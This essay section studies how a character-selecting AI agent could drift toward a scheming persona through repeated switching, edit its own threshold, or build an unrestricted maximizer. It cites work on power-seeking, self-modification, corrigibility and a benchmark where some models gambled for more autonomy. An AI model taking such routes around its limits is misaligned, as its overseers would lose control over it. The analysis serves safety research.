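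## Does repeated selection turn into consequentialism?

Each choice of a character may be a small search, but an agent can choose many times. If the charity's agent chooses again before each of thirty letters, with three characters eligible every time, there are 3³⁰ possible sequences of characters, or about 200 trillion. A critic can therefore object that the rule restrains each choice but not the agent as a whole. An agent that gives every letter to whichever character is expected to get the best results is planning by results, with the characters as its options. The objection is right about some versions of the rule and wrong about others, depending largely on how often the agent switches characters and whether its own letters affect which characters are eligible.

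### The cost of a switch

A single choice makes any course of conduct at most 1/τ times as likely as under imitation. To see what happens over many letters, suppose the agent is playing character c and sends letter a when the text so far is x. By Bayes' theorem,

P(a|c,x) / P(a|x) = P(c|x,a) / P(c|x).

The left-hand side is the letter's probability under c divided by its probability under plain imitation. The right-hand side is the factor by which the letter raises c's probability. Over a whole correspondence, these factors multiply. Each letter starts from the probability at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate probabilities cancel, and the product is c's final probability divided by its initial one. The final probability cannot exceed 1 and the initial one is at least τ, so the limit is still 1/τ, however many letters the agent writes. Reconsidering its character before every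 letter therefore doesn't raise the limit, as long as the agent keeps choosing the same one.

If it switches from c to d, the cancelling stops at the switch, because the first part ends with c's probability and the second begins with d's. Each part can contribute a factor of up to 1/τ. With k switches there are k+1 parts, so the limit is (1/τ)^(k+1). The table applies this to τ = 0.05 and a disaster that imitation would cause once in 10,000 negotiations.

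| Switches | Limit on any increase | Limit on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 times | 0.002 |
| 1 | 400 times | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8,000 times | 0.8 |
| 3 | 160,000 times | none |

These numbers are upper limits, and the actual factor can be much smaller. Suppose the expert negotiator opens with a threat to walk away, which raises the negotiator's probability from 0.10 to 0.31, a factor of 3.1. If the schemer takes over at a probability of 0.25, its letters can contribute a further factor of at most 4. The whole correspondence is therefore at most 12.5 times as likely as under imitation, well below the general limit of 400 for one switch.

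An unlucky case can still come close to the ceiling. Suppose c starts at a probability of 0.05 and writes letters so distinctive that c's probability rises to 0.95. The remaining 0.05 belongs to d, who then takes over and writes letters that nobody else would write, so d's probability rises to 1. The two increases are factors of 19 and 20, which multiply to 380. Imitation would almost never produce such a correspondence, because it begins as the work of one rare person and ends as the work of another.

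The calculation also assumes that the supplier's replies provide no new evidence about who is writing. If the negotiator's probability has risen to 0.5 and a suspicious reply lowers it to 0.1, the negotiator's later letters can raise it again. The agent then gains an extra factor of up to five without switching.

### Following whoever is best right now

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same choice using policies, or rules for choosing actions, instead of characters. They start with several ready-made policies and want to combine them. In *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) describe two basic methods. The first follows the policy that does best overall, which corresponds to choosing a character once. They say this is often inadequate because it makes no use of policies that are worse overall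 but better in particular states. The second, max-following, switches in every state to the policy with the highest value there, meaning the highest expected total reward from that state to the end.

*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) shows that max-following does at least as well as the best single policy if the values are accurate. This is because it switches policies only when the new one has at least as high an expected reward for the rest of the task, so switching never lowers the expected total.

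Max-following can also do far better than either of the policies it chooses between. In one of the paper's examples, three states lie in a row, and each move to a neighbouring state earns a point. One policy always moves right and the other always moves left, so each earns at most two points before it gets stuck at the end of the row. Max-following turns round at each end, so it earns a point at every step, or 100 points in 100 steps.

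The team also tested the idea on simulated robot arms. They combined pairs of policies trained for different tasks, such as putting a box into a bin and pushing a plate, to perform a new task, such as pushing the box. The combination always did at least as well as the better policy, and it sometimes succeeded at a task where neither policy ever had. Testing characters separately may therefore not be enough to show that an agent is safe. The charity might find that no single character can bankrupt a supplier, but an agent that switches among them might still be able to.

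Max-following is also less reliable when the values contain errors. In another example, a tiny error in the first state makes the agent lose about 98 of 98 points. Repeated choices also give a faulty scorer more chances to make a mistake. If it wildly overrates one option in a hundred, a single choice among three characters has a 3% chance of including such an error. Thirty fresh choices have a 60% chance of including at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

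### What a fixed list prevents

Max-following still falls short of full planning because it values each policy as if the agent would follow it to the end. Hussing and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze. The best plan from the starting state is to go left, then up, and then stay in a state that gives one point per step, which earns 98 points over 100 steps. The available policies are "always left", "always up" and "always right". Neither of the first two reaches the rewarding state from the start, so both are valued at zero. The third earns a tiny reward immediately, so max-following goes right and earns nothing more.

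In the charity's case, the best plan might be for the schemer to frighten the supplier and then for the clerk to offer a reassuring contract. An agent that scores each character as if it would write all the remaining letters cannot choose this plan in advance, though it may end up following it.

A small change to the scoring removes this limitation. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) combines max-following with a standard improvement step. The agent scores each possible action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best policy in the state that follows. In the maze, going left leads to a state where "always up" is worth 98 points, so the agent now goes left.

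A designer could then add the improved policy to the list, work out its values, improve it again and repeat. This is policy iteration, a classic method that reaches the best possible policy in any finite environment if the values are exact. The improvement step is essential because adding the plain max-following policy to the list would change nothing. Its value is already at least as high as that of any other policy on the list in every state, so the agent would follow it everywhere.

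A fixed list of characters blocks this process. A mixture that threatens like the schemer and reassures like the clerk can join the list only if such a person is plausible under the model. But the charity could accidentally remove this protection by training the model on the agent's most successful correspondence. The mixture would then become plausible, and the next round of selection could build on it.

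The scorer can also make the list ineffective, even when every choice comes from it. Suppose it forecasts what will happen if the clerk writes one letter and the agent then keeps choosing the best character each time. With repeated improvement, this becomes policy iteration with characters as moves, and it finds the most profitable order in which to use them. The critic's description fits this version exactly, because the characters restrict what each letter may say but not the plan that the letters serve.

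### How a letter makes the schemer plausible

As the first section showed, a threat can make the schemer eligible if the agent's own letters count as evidence. Much milder letters can do the same. If a letter setting a 24-hour deadline is twice as likely from the schemer as from the mixture as a whole, sending it doubles the schemer's probability from 0.04 to 0.08, past the threshold of 0.05. A letter only 1.25 times as likely would be enough.

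The program has the information to identify the letter's author, because it chose the negotiator who set the deadline. The model doesn't have this information, so it treats the letter as evidence about an unknown author.

The effect can be large. Suppose every letter either threatens to walk away or makes a polite request, with the same probabilities as before, and the agent starts as the negotiator.

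| Polite letters before the first threat | Chance | Schemer's probability after the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.07 |

In each row the schemer becomes eligible and takes over. In the remaining 34% of negotiations, the negotiator writes three polite letters. Politeness is more typical of other characters, so the negotiator's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.044 and the reformer takes over. By the fourth letter, the schemer is in charge in 66% of negotiations and the reformer in the other 34%. Plain imitation would have played the schemer in 4% of negotiations, and an agent that chose once would never have played it.

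Once the schemer is in charge, it is hard to remove, because a character's letters tend to be more typical of that character than of others and so raise its probability on average. There was a similar effect with the silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where a few empty messages led the base model to predict more of them.

This can happen without anyone intending it, but a scorer that takes later switches into account would make it deliberate. It would score a threatening first letter higher partly because the letter makes the schemer eligible, so the agent would be planning around the threshold.

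### Can any scorer steer the agent towards power?

An agent that plans by results is especially worrying if many different goals would lead it to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency does not require perfect optimization. They use "seeking power" to mean, roughly, keeping many options open.

They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes. A ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and four of them give the 10 to a fruit. A maximizer therefore stays alive under four of the six. So does an agent that tries to get the lowest utility, because four of the six also give the 0 to a fruit.

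A decision procedure is retargetable if reassigning the utilities in this way can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, then for a broad class of procedures, at least n times as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, satisficers, agents that keep the best of k random options, and quantilizers. Mild optimization therefore does not automatically protect against power-seeking.

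The result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, though, and a quantilizer's safety comes from a base distribution that is far from uniform. If the ghost would catch a purely imitative Pac-Man 98% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would survive at most 4% of the time, whatever the utilities. The paper's more general theorem covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options. The best-plausible-character rule also depends on how plausible the characters are, so that theorem doesn't cover it either.

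The switching bound shows when the rule can resist retargeting. If imitation would lead the agent to seize control of a supplier's accounts once in 10,000 negotiations, an agent that chooses once will do so at most once in 500, even if the scorer is designed to encourage it. With three switches, the bound no longer limits how often a scorer could succeed. The fairest version of the critic's charge seems to be that repeated selection removes the guarantee that nobody can steer the agent towards power, even though it doesn't make the agent desire power.

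Whether an agent is retargetable also depends on its capability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room. No choice of rewards could make DQN explore the rest of the level, so it was not retargetable in that respect, though algorithms that explore better can be. Switching among characters may also make an agent more retargetable, since the robot experiments show that a combination of policies can succeed where each policy alone fails.

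The theorems count ways of assigning utilities, regardless of how likely people are to choose each one. A charity, for example, will not pick its scorer at random. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

### Where does the skill come from?

Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a more informal argument, based on where an AI's abilities come from. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie and steal whenever this serves its goals, unless researchers invent new methods to prevent it. His argument starts from achievements such as running an innovative company for years or founding a new science. Random actions would almost never produce these, so something must explain how an AI finds the right ones.

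Byrnes sees only two explanations for an AI's abilities that work in practice. One is consequentialism, which tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". The other is imitation of skilled people, which does not make an AI ruthless, because most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, but that superintelligence will need consequentialism.

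This last step rests on a thought experiment in which millions of AIs work in a sealed box for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, the AIs need a way to select which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes will build on one another. According to Byrnes, the test has to be whether the ideas work. As the AIs keep learning from what passes the test, they gradually lose the habits they learned from people.

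The best-plausible-character rule combines the two sources, because the model's skill comes from imitation and the scorer selects by consequences. If the agent chooses a character once, selection contributes at most 4.3 bits, too little to explain much of its skill. If it can choose again for each of thirty letters, the maximum is about 130 bits. By Byrnes's reasoning, the agent should become more ruthless as that number grows. But the rule alone doesn't change the model, so every character keeps the human habits. Those habits would fade only if the charity kept training the model on the letters that scored best.

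Several readers doubted that there are only two explanations. One suggested that AIs could think for a long time in a careful, human way and then learn from their best conclusions. Byrnes expects errors to accumulate, because the AI would also learn its mistaken conclusions and become more confident in them. Another reader pointed out that people update on surprising observations all the time, which seems to be neither imitation nor a dangerous pursuit of goals.

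Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan well enough to build a civilization and most are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and credits the social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. Byrnes thinks a comparable solution for AI probably exists, but nobody has found it.

Another objection is that selection can favour honesty. Someone who pretended to care about friends and exploited them whenever possible would probably end up with few close friends, because people are good at reading one another. Developers can observe an AI far more closely than friends observe each other, and can repeat a situation to see how the AI behaves. Byrnes replies that a superintelligent AI could work out what its overseers are looking for and behave well only when they might be watching.

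In the charity example, a supplier who has caught the schemer bluffing will punish it in the next negotiation, so a score based on many years of dealings would favour honest characters, but a score based on one contract would not. The readers' objection is strongest when bad conduct is easy to discover and the scorer waits long enough to measure the consequences.

### Do models already decide by expected value?

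If models increasingly decide by calculating expected results, the rule's characters and its scorer may both become more consequentialist, however rarely the agent switches. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) gives some evidence of such a trend. The researchers repeatedly offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, to find the sure amount at which a model was indifferent. In one version, the gamble paid either 20 tokens or nothing, so its expected value was 10.

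For OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. On the test's scale, 9.49 tokens corresponds to choosing purely by expected value. The story around a gamble also had less effect on newer models' decisions. It significantly changed the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 21 conditions, GPT-4o in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13, but did so in at most one condition for each of their successors.

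Older models usually calculated the expected value correctly but gave other considerations more weight, so an inability to do the arithmetic does not explain their choices. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% to 93% between the two GPT models.

In one scenario, an AI system could either make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash took the gamble because its average of 45 was higher. Claude Opus 5 preferred a guarantee even when it was as low as 14, and its stated reason was that its own autonomy was not the right thing to maximize. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic scenarios. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the team left it out of the main analysis. Building more capable models therefore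 does not inevitably produce the trend.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn against concluding that models maximize expected value in general. GPT-5.6 was neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average but became about 8% risk-averse at $10 million, and three other leading models also grew more cautious as the stakes rose. The tests used only even odds, but the disasters that matter most for safety are rare. Being neutral about risk also doesn't imply being ruthless, since an honest person may accept a fair bet.

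The findings matter most for the scorer. Suppose the schemer's average of 9 comes from a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring nothing. A scorer that calculates averages will rank the schemer above a negotiator who reliably scores 7. A more cautious scorer, which treats the schemer's gamble as worth no more than a certain 6.5, will rank the negotiator higher. A charity that replaces its scorer with a newer model may therefore get a different character without changing the rule.

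We can infer less about the characters from these results. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro still became noticeably more cautious in only one scenario, which asked them to manage a pension fund for teachers. The researchers suspect that the training data contains specific advice about prudent investment. A role with well-known standards may therefore restore some of the restraint that a bare gamble does not elicit, which would help a rule that relies on roles. But one scenario is thin evidence, and the experiment did not include a program that switched roles between decisions.

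### Limiting the plan, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to choose a character only once. This keeps the limit at 1/τ and prevents the agent from arranging characters in an advantageous order. But it gives up everything that max-following gains. If the supplier turns out to be dishonest after ten letters, the charity will still have a negotiator suited to an honest supplier. The agent also has to choose when it knows least, before the supplier has written anything.

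The charity could instead allow a few switches and raise the threshold to compensate. The table shows the threshold needed to keep the overall limit at 20 times, and the character that would win at the start.

| Switches allowed | Threshold needed | First character | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Expert negotiator | 7 |
| 1 | 0.22 | Reformer | 6 |
| 2 | 0.37 | Careful clerk | 4 |

On these figures, flexibility allows large departures from imitation. A program could reduce them by keeping a running total of the agent's departures and allowing a switch only if the total will stay within the limit. But this would not necessarily exclude the schemer, because a limit on departures from the model's predictions cannot exclude a character that the model has come to predict. After the negotiator's opening threat, for example, switching to the schemer leads to a total of at most 12.5, which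 is within a limit of 20.

To prevent that, the charity could fix the reference distribution, which means judging eligibility by the probabilities from before the agent's first letter. The schemer's probability then stays at 0.04 whatever the agent writes.

The agent then switches only if the scores change, but such a switch can weaken the bound. After two threatening letters, the clerk's current probability is only 0.008, but its original 0.55 still makes it eligible. Switching to the clerk could then add a factor of about 120. The charity can avoid this by requiring a character to pass the test with both the original and the current probabilities. The agent will then ignore some useful evidence. For example, news of a shortage might make a tougher negotiator reasonable, but a character who was implausible at the start would remain excluded. The charity could let the supplier's letters,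 but not the agent's own, change the original probabilities. The supplier could then influence which characters are eligible by choosing what to write.

Scoring characters by traits removes much of the reason to switch, because a character's honesty should stay roughly the same while the profit it promises changes with every reply. A schemer that scores 1 out of 10 for honesty will not win merely because a threatening letter has made it plausible. Of the remedies discussed here, only this one still works after the schemer has passed the plausibility threshold.

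Repeated selection can still do harm because, as one reader of Byrnes's essay noted, a long search can also find ways to fool a trait score. If the charity rescored honesty before every letter, the agent would have thirty chances to find a character that only looked honest. Scoring each character once, before the talks, would avoid this. But then the clerk, who gets weaker results, would write every letter, including those to a supplier who was cheating.

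## Would the agent keep the rule on reflection?

Every safeguard so far depends on the charity setting the threshold and the agent working within it. But an agent that writes and runs code may be able to edit the file that contains τ, or write a second agent with no threshold. A decision rule is stable under reflection if an agent that follows the rule would keep it even when able to do either.

The selector, the program that scores and picks characters, could make the change if it treats settings of τ as further options to rank. The character in charge could also make it by editing the file between letters. The charity therefore has to ask both whether the selection procedure would pick itself again and whether the expert negotiator would accept a selector's control. The answers can differ. The selector could lower τ overnight even if the negotiator would never touch the file, and locking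 the selector doesn't stop the negotiator from writing an unrestricted assistant.

### Scoring the threshold itself

Suppose the selector rates each setting of τ by the score of the character it would select. If scores are based on results, it would lower τ to 0.04 to get the schemer's 9 instead of the negotiator's 7. The same thing happens with any list of characters, because lowering τ only adds candidates and so can never reduce the highest score.

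Scoring by honesty removes the reason to lower the threshold τ in the charity's case, because the clerk already wins with 9. But it gives the selector no reason to keep τ where it is, so if one of the unnamed others were a saint who scored 10, the selector would lower τ far enough to include the saint.

The scorer is safer from tampering than τ is. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a distinction that Daniel Dewey drew in 2011. An agent that seeks a high reading from a reward device has a reason to tamper with the device, but an agent that uses its present device to judge the expected outcomes of its plans does not, because the device gives a poor rating to a plan that only produces false readings. Likewise, the charity's present scorer would find no extra savings in a plan to install a scorer that gives everyone 10, but it would find real savings in a plan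 to lower τ.

### Why a quantilizer might build a maximizer

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. The fraction q limits how the agent chooses, but the utility function it uses to rank its options doesn't depend on q. A successor without the limit therefore looks like a good way to get more utility.

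Suppose that 2% of people who set up negotiating software would write a plain maximizer, and that doing so has the highest expected score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would write one 20% of the time, which is its upper limit, because it ranks actions by score. An agent playing the expert negotiator has the same upper limit, because the negotiator's probability is 0.10. But the negotiator doesn't rank actions, and might be no more inclined to write a maximizer than anybody else, in which case the agent would write one only 2% of the time. This is one of the few ways in which choosing a character seems clearly better than choosing actions.

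Researchers call a property "tiling" if agents that have it will pass it on. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* defines the term more exactly. A set of properties tiles if self-modification is guaranteed to preserve them whenever both the agent and its successor have them. Demski considers self-trust the main obstacle to proving such results. An agent has to trust a successor without predicting everything it will do, much as a driver plans a route through a new city without planning each turn of the wheel.

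*Embedded Agency* describes two ways this trust can fail. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, which follows from a theorem in logic by Martin Löb. If they instead trust their future selves without any reason, they can put a task off forever because they always expect to do it later. The positive results the paper reports cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers.

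### Do satisficers want to become maximizers?

Even satisficers may not stay as they are. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong compares two agents that share a utility function U. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes takes another, so

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

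Any plan that would satisfy the satisficer should therefore work at least as well if a maximizer carries it out. If the plan is complicated and rewriting its own code is easy, the satisficer's simplest option may be to turn itself into a maximizer and then carry out the plan.

A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. Becoming a maximizer before the toss would raise it to 9, because she would then refuse the 9 and get 10.

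Other readers quickly found limits to the argument. If Sally could plan her whole strategy in advance, she would refuse the first prize and have no need to rewrite herself. If she valued nothing beyond 9 paperclips, she would gain nothing by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. A satisficer whose current behavior meets its target is also free to stay as it is. The title is therefore too strong, because many satisficers don't want to become maximizers, though nothing in their design makes them avoid it.

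The argument is stronger against an agent that scores by results and may edit τ. Such an agent prefers a score of 9 to 7, and only the threshold keeps it from getting 9. The argument is weaker against the reversed rule from the third section, which picks the most plausible character with a score of at least S. With S = 7, the negotiator already meets the target, so the agent gains nothing by its own standard from an edit. But if prices rise and no plausible character can reach 7, the agent is in the same position as Sally.

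Armstrong allows one exception, for cases where other agents penalize maximizers. Suppose suppliers can inspect the charity's software and offer terms worth 3 extra points to an agent whose threshold is locked at 0.05. The negotiator now brings in 10 points and the schemer 9, so the lock is the better choice even if only results count. But once the supplier has signed, the agent would gain by removing the lock.

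Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) discusses a similar puzzle, Transparent Newcomb, in which an agent can see that a large box is empty and must decide whether to take the money in a small one. Two standard decision theories, causal and evidential, recommend taking it, since some money is better than none. Updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy without regard to what the agent has since observed, recommends leaving it, because agents who would leave the small box find the large one filled. By the same reasoning, an updateless agent would keep τ after the signature, because suppliers make the generous offer only to agents that would. A results-driven agent therefore has a reason to keep the rule, but only while suppliers can predict and care about its conduct.

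### Letting the agent improve its own rule

A charity might want the agent to revise its rule, since 0.05 was only a guess. Demski's recursive quantilizers are meant to make such revision safe. The version in *Recursive Quantilizers II* starts from human feedback and lets the system improve its interpretation of that feedback. It selects among question-answering systems, which are programs that can give advice on any question, including how to choose the next question-answering system.

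1. People supply a distribution over such systems that they consider safe, and a method for scoring them.
2. A quantilizer draws from the top fraction q, which produces a new distribution.
3. The program draws two systems independently from the new distribution. It asks one for a better scoring method and the other for a safe distribution.
4. It quantilizes again, using their answers, and repeats the last two steps until another round makes no difference.

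The independent draws mean that no system judges itself. To save computation, a trained model would approximate the distribution after each round.

Demski identifies two serious problems. One round of quantilizing can raise the probability of catastrophe from c to at most c/q, but this design quantilizes repeatedly. If c is 1 in 10,000 and q is 0.1, the limit is 1 in 1,000 after one round. If each round starts from a distribution no safer than the last round's result, the limit rises to 1 in 100 after two rounds and 1 in 10 after three. After four rounds it reaches 1 and no longer constrains the probability.

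The other problem is drift. If a random draw picks a system with slightly wrong values, that system helps choose the next one, and nothing in the procedure necessarily corrects the error. Demski suspects that for every system with the right values there are many with different values that are just as consistent. Suppose that one candidate in a million is both capable and well-intentioned, and ten in a million would lead to disaster. Finding the good one requires a q of about one in a million, but c is ten times that, so the bound is useless.

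The first comment under the essay proposes a distance limit. Each round would draw only systems close to the current one, so people would need to assume only that disastrous changes are rare near a good system. Whether this works depends on how the program measures distance. A small change in a system's internal numbers might reverse its values, so comparing systems' answers would be better. But a system could give nearly the same answers as the current one and still recommend a successor with reversed values. The program would also have to compare the answers of the successors, and of their successors, and each extra comparison makes suitable systems harder to find.

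In the charity's case, a limit on how far the number τ may move would allow the tiny edit that lets the schemer in, but a limit on how much the agent's letters may change would probably block it.

The comment also proposes that the process stop unless the next system is better than the current one and all earlier ones. A stricter version requires improvement in several respects at once, and perhaps a halving of the estimated risk of catastrophe each time. If the risk in the first round were 1 in 1,000 and every later round halved it, the total risk would stay below 1 in 500 over any number of rounds. For the charity, an edit that raises results from 7 to 9 but lowers honesty from 6 to 1 would satisfy a condition on results alone and fail one that also required honesty to improve.

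However, the estimate of risk comes from the earlier systems, and the commenter concedes that a single bad estimate could be catastrophic. Another participant would preserve something simpler, such as a rule that the agent returns to a safe default outside a list of approved situations, which people extend over time. An agent that keeps this rule gives up some usefulness, but people can check much more easily whether its successor also keeps the rule.

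### A reason to keep the limit: doubt about the score

The essay *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* tries to remove the motive for abandoning quantilization. It first proves that, for an agent with an ordinary utility function, a random mixture can be the best choice only if every option in it is equally good. The quantilizer in the third section averaged 7.8 by mixing the schemer and the negotiator, but it would score higher by its own measure if it always played the schemer. Any agent that randomizes over unequal options therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself.

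An infrafunction replaces the single utility function with a set of them, and rates each course of action by its worst result across the set. For quantilization, the set contains every function V that differs from the agent's estimate U by at most ε on average under the base distribution D:

Σ D(a) |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε.

This describes an agent that knows its score is corrupted but believes the corruption is small for ordinary conduct. If it takes action a with probability P(a), its worst-case value is

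Σ P(a) U(a) − ε × (the largest value of P(a)/D(a)).

The penalty has this form because the worst case concentrates all the error on the action whose probability the agent has increased most. The agent's best response is to spread the increase evenly over the highest-scoring options, as a quantilizer does. The arithmetic is the same as in Carey's guarantee, with ε replacing the hidden loss k. The table gives the values for the charity's characters when ε is 0.1.

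| Choice | Average score | Largest increase | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.1 | none | 5.0 |
| Always the negotiator | 7.0 | 10 times | 6.0 |
| Always the schemer | 9.0 | 25 times | 6.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.14 | 7.6 | 7.1 times | 6.9 |

An agent with these beliefs wouldn't turn itself into a maximizer, because the quantilizer has the highest value by the agent's own standard. For the same reason, it wouldn't keep the threshold rule. If it had to play a single character, it would prefer the schemer to the negotiator. The infrafunction that makes quantilizers stable therefore also gives the charity's agent a reason to delete τ.

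A different set of utility functions does support the threshold. Suppose the agent believes that its scores are exactly right for characters with a probability of at least 0.05 and could be wrong by any amount for the rest. Any plan that includes the schemer then has an unlimited worst-case loss, so the agent always plays the negotiator and sees an edit to τ as a disaster. Because the threshold expresses the agent's own doubts, the agent has no motive to work around it. But the belief is hard to defend, because it is implausible that a scorer is perfect at a probability of 0.05 and useless at 0.049. An agent that learned more about schemers would reasonably change its mind.

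The essay also proves that an agent can keep its infrafunction over time. After any history of events, acting on a suitably updated version of it does at least as well, by the agent's original standard, as switching to any other goal. The essay acknowledges that the update is awkward because it depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. This is because the agent can be less concerned with a utility function that its conduct in other histories already satisfies.

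One commenter argues that this result is about keeping the same goal, while the practical danger is that an agent builds an optimizer that lacks the agent's safeguards. On this view, stability depends mostly on the assumption that the average error is small. If that assumption holds for whole policies, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses once is already stable, because a policy that builds a harmful optimizer must have been very improbable to begin with. The same argument applies to the threshold rule if the agent chooses a character once. Editing τ is then one more action with a base probability. If imitation would lead to such an edit once in 100,000 negotiations, the rule allows it at most once in 5,000, and the estimate of harm can include everything a successor would do afterwards.

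The base probability is hard to know, because measuring how often a supposedly safe agent does something terrible would require running it many times, including the times when it does the terrible thing. The commenter also warns that the highest-scoring part of a broad distribution may consist mostly of policies that create optimizers. And an agent that judges whole outcomes by their worst case has an incentive to stop people from bringing about unfamiliar situations, since its scores could be most wrong there.

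### Promoting honesty honestly

A character might also keep the rule because changing it would be the kind of thing the character doesn't do. In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, Peli Grietzer describes praxis-based values, which have the form "promote x x-ingly", such as promoting peace peacefully or science scientifically. An agent that merely maximized its lifetime honesty might deceive its developers now to stop them from making it less honest later. A flat ban on lying would avoid this, but Grietzer thinks an advanced AI would find ways around a ban or remove it.

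Grietzer's definition assumes that every action has a rating for x. The value of an action is the sum of two bounded terms. The first depends on the action's own rating, and the second on the total rating the agent expects from its future actions. The agent will accept a small lapse now for a large gain later, but because the second term has the tighter bound, it will refuse some large lapses no matter how large the later gain.

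Suppose the negotiator can earn up to 10 points for honesty in its present action and up to 3 for its future honesty. It discovers that one lie to a supplier would expose a ring of fraudsters and prevent a million lies. An honest letter earns 9 points for the present and the lie earns 1, so lying loses 8 points. The future term can make up at most 3 of these, and strictly speaking it counts only the negotiator's own honesty. Grietzer suggests that a richer version could add a still smaller term for the conduct of other agents. If that term has a limit of 1, the lie can gain at most 4 points, and the negotiator refuses to lie whether doing so would prevent ten lies or ten million. An agent that only minimized the total number of lies would lie once to prevent two lies.

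Some people will think the negotiator is wrong to refuse, especially if the fraudsters are selling fake medicine. The refusal also depends entirely on the bounds. If the limit on the future term were 10 instead of 3, the negotiator might lie for the sake of its own later honesty.

Even the original bounds allow small lapses. An evasive letter that earns 7 loses only 2 points, so it is worth writing if it brings a gain of 3 later. The negotiator could then be slightly evasive in letter after letter, each time expecting to be perfectly honest from the next one onwards, much like the agents that put tasks off forever. An accurate forecast of its own conduct would prevent this, because the negotiator would see that it was never going to write the honest letters.

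The same calculation applies to becoming a maximizer. Secretly editing τ would deceive the charity, so it rates low on honesty, and no future benefit can make up for that. The future term also counts against it, because the schemer who takes over will lie. Grietzer suggests in a footnote that such values may be more stable than an optimizer's, because an optimizer risks creating another optimizer with different aims. By analogy, a democracy whose security agency follows a civic code may be more secure than one whose agency is as unrestrained as the KGB.

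But honesty forbids only the deception, so an honest negotiator could still lower the threshold if it told the charity what it had done and why. To rule this out, the character must also value corrigibility, which means accepting correction and control by the people in charge. A character that promotes corrigibility in a corrigible way would ask before changing the file. It would also let the charity replace it with any other character, whereas one that valued only honesty might resist being replaced by the schemer. Grietzer adds that an AI's values must be in harmony with one another and with its training for useful work, which is a demanding condition for a negotiator whose employer wants savings.

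Such a value can last only if acting on it now tends to make it easier to act on later. Grietzer illustrates this with two routes to great acting. An actor could become President of the United States and use the fame to attract the best directors, or act well in a regional theatre, which attracts better directors, who in turn improve the actor's work. Honest dealing can work like the regional theatre, because a supplier who trusts the negotiator answers frankly and makes further honest dealing easier, though a supplier who exploits every frank admission makes it harder.

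One reader called the idea circular. This seems unfair as long as someone can rate an action's honesty without referring to the value that promotes it, but the proposal then depends on the quality of those ratings. Grietzer is also unsure whether ordinary training would produce values with this structure. The best-plausible-character rule doesn't require training them, since many people in the training text presumably have them already. However, those values guide only the character's actions, and the selector can still lower τ without input from the negotiator.

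### An early experiment on reflection

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether language models are becoming more likely to revise their own commitments. The paper notes that long tasks require an agent to abandon plans that aren't working. It describes a plan as a stack, with the broadest aims at the top and the next small step at the bottom. An efficient agent steps back to a level of the stack whenever rebuilding the plan from there, with everything it now knows, would change what it does. If it applies this test at every level, it will eventually examine its highest aims too, and drop any that don't hold up, even if it had acted on them reliably until then.

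The researchers measured stepping back by giving GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations to solve. The models had to start by factoring, which was the wrong approach for these equations, and switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. Every 50 characters in each solution, the researchers asked the model whether it should change its approach, then compared its answers with the point where it had actually switched. GPT-4 answered yes more often shortly before its actual switch, as an efficient agent would, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The result is fragile because different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the researchers had to choose one wording arbitrarily.

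In a second test, the models chose repeatedly among three levers with average rewards of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently best and none reliably settled on the lever with the highest reward.

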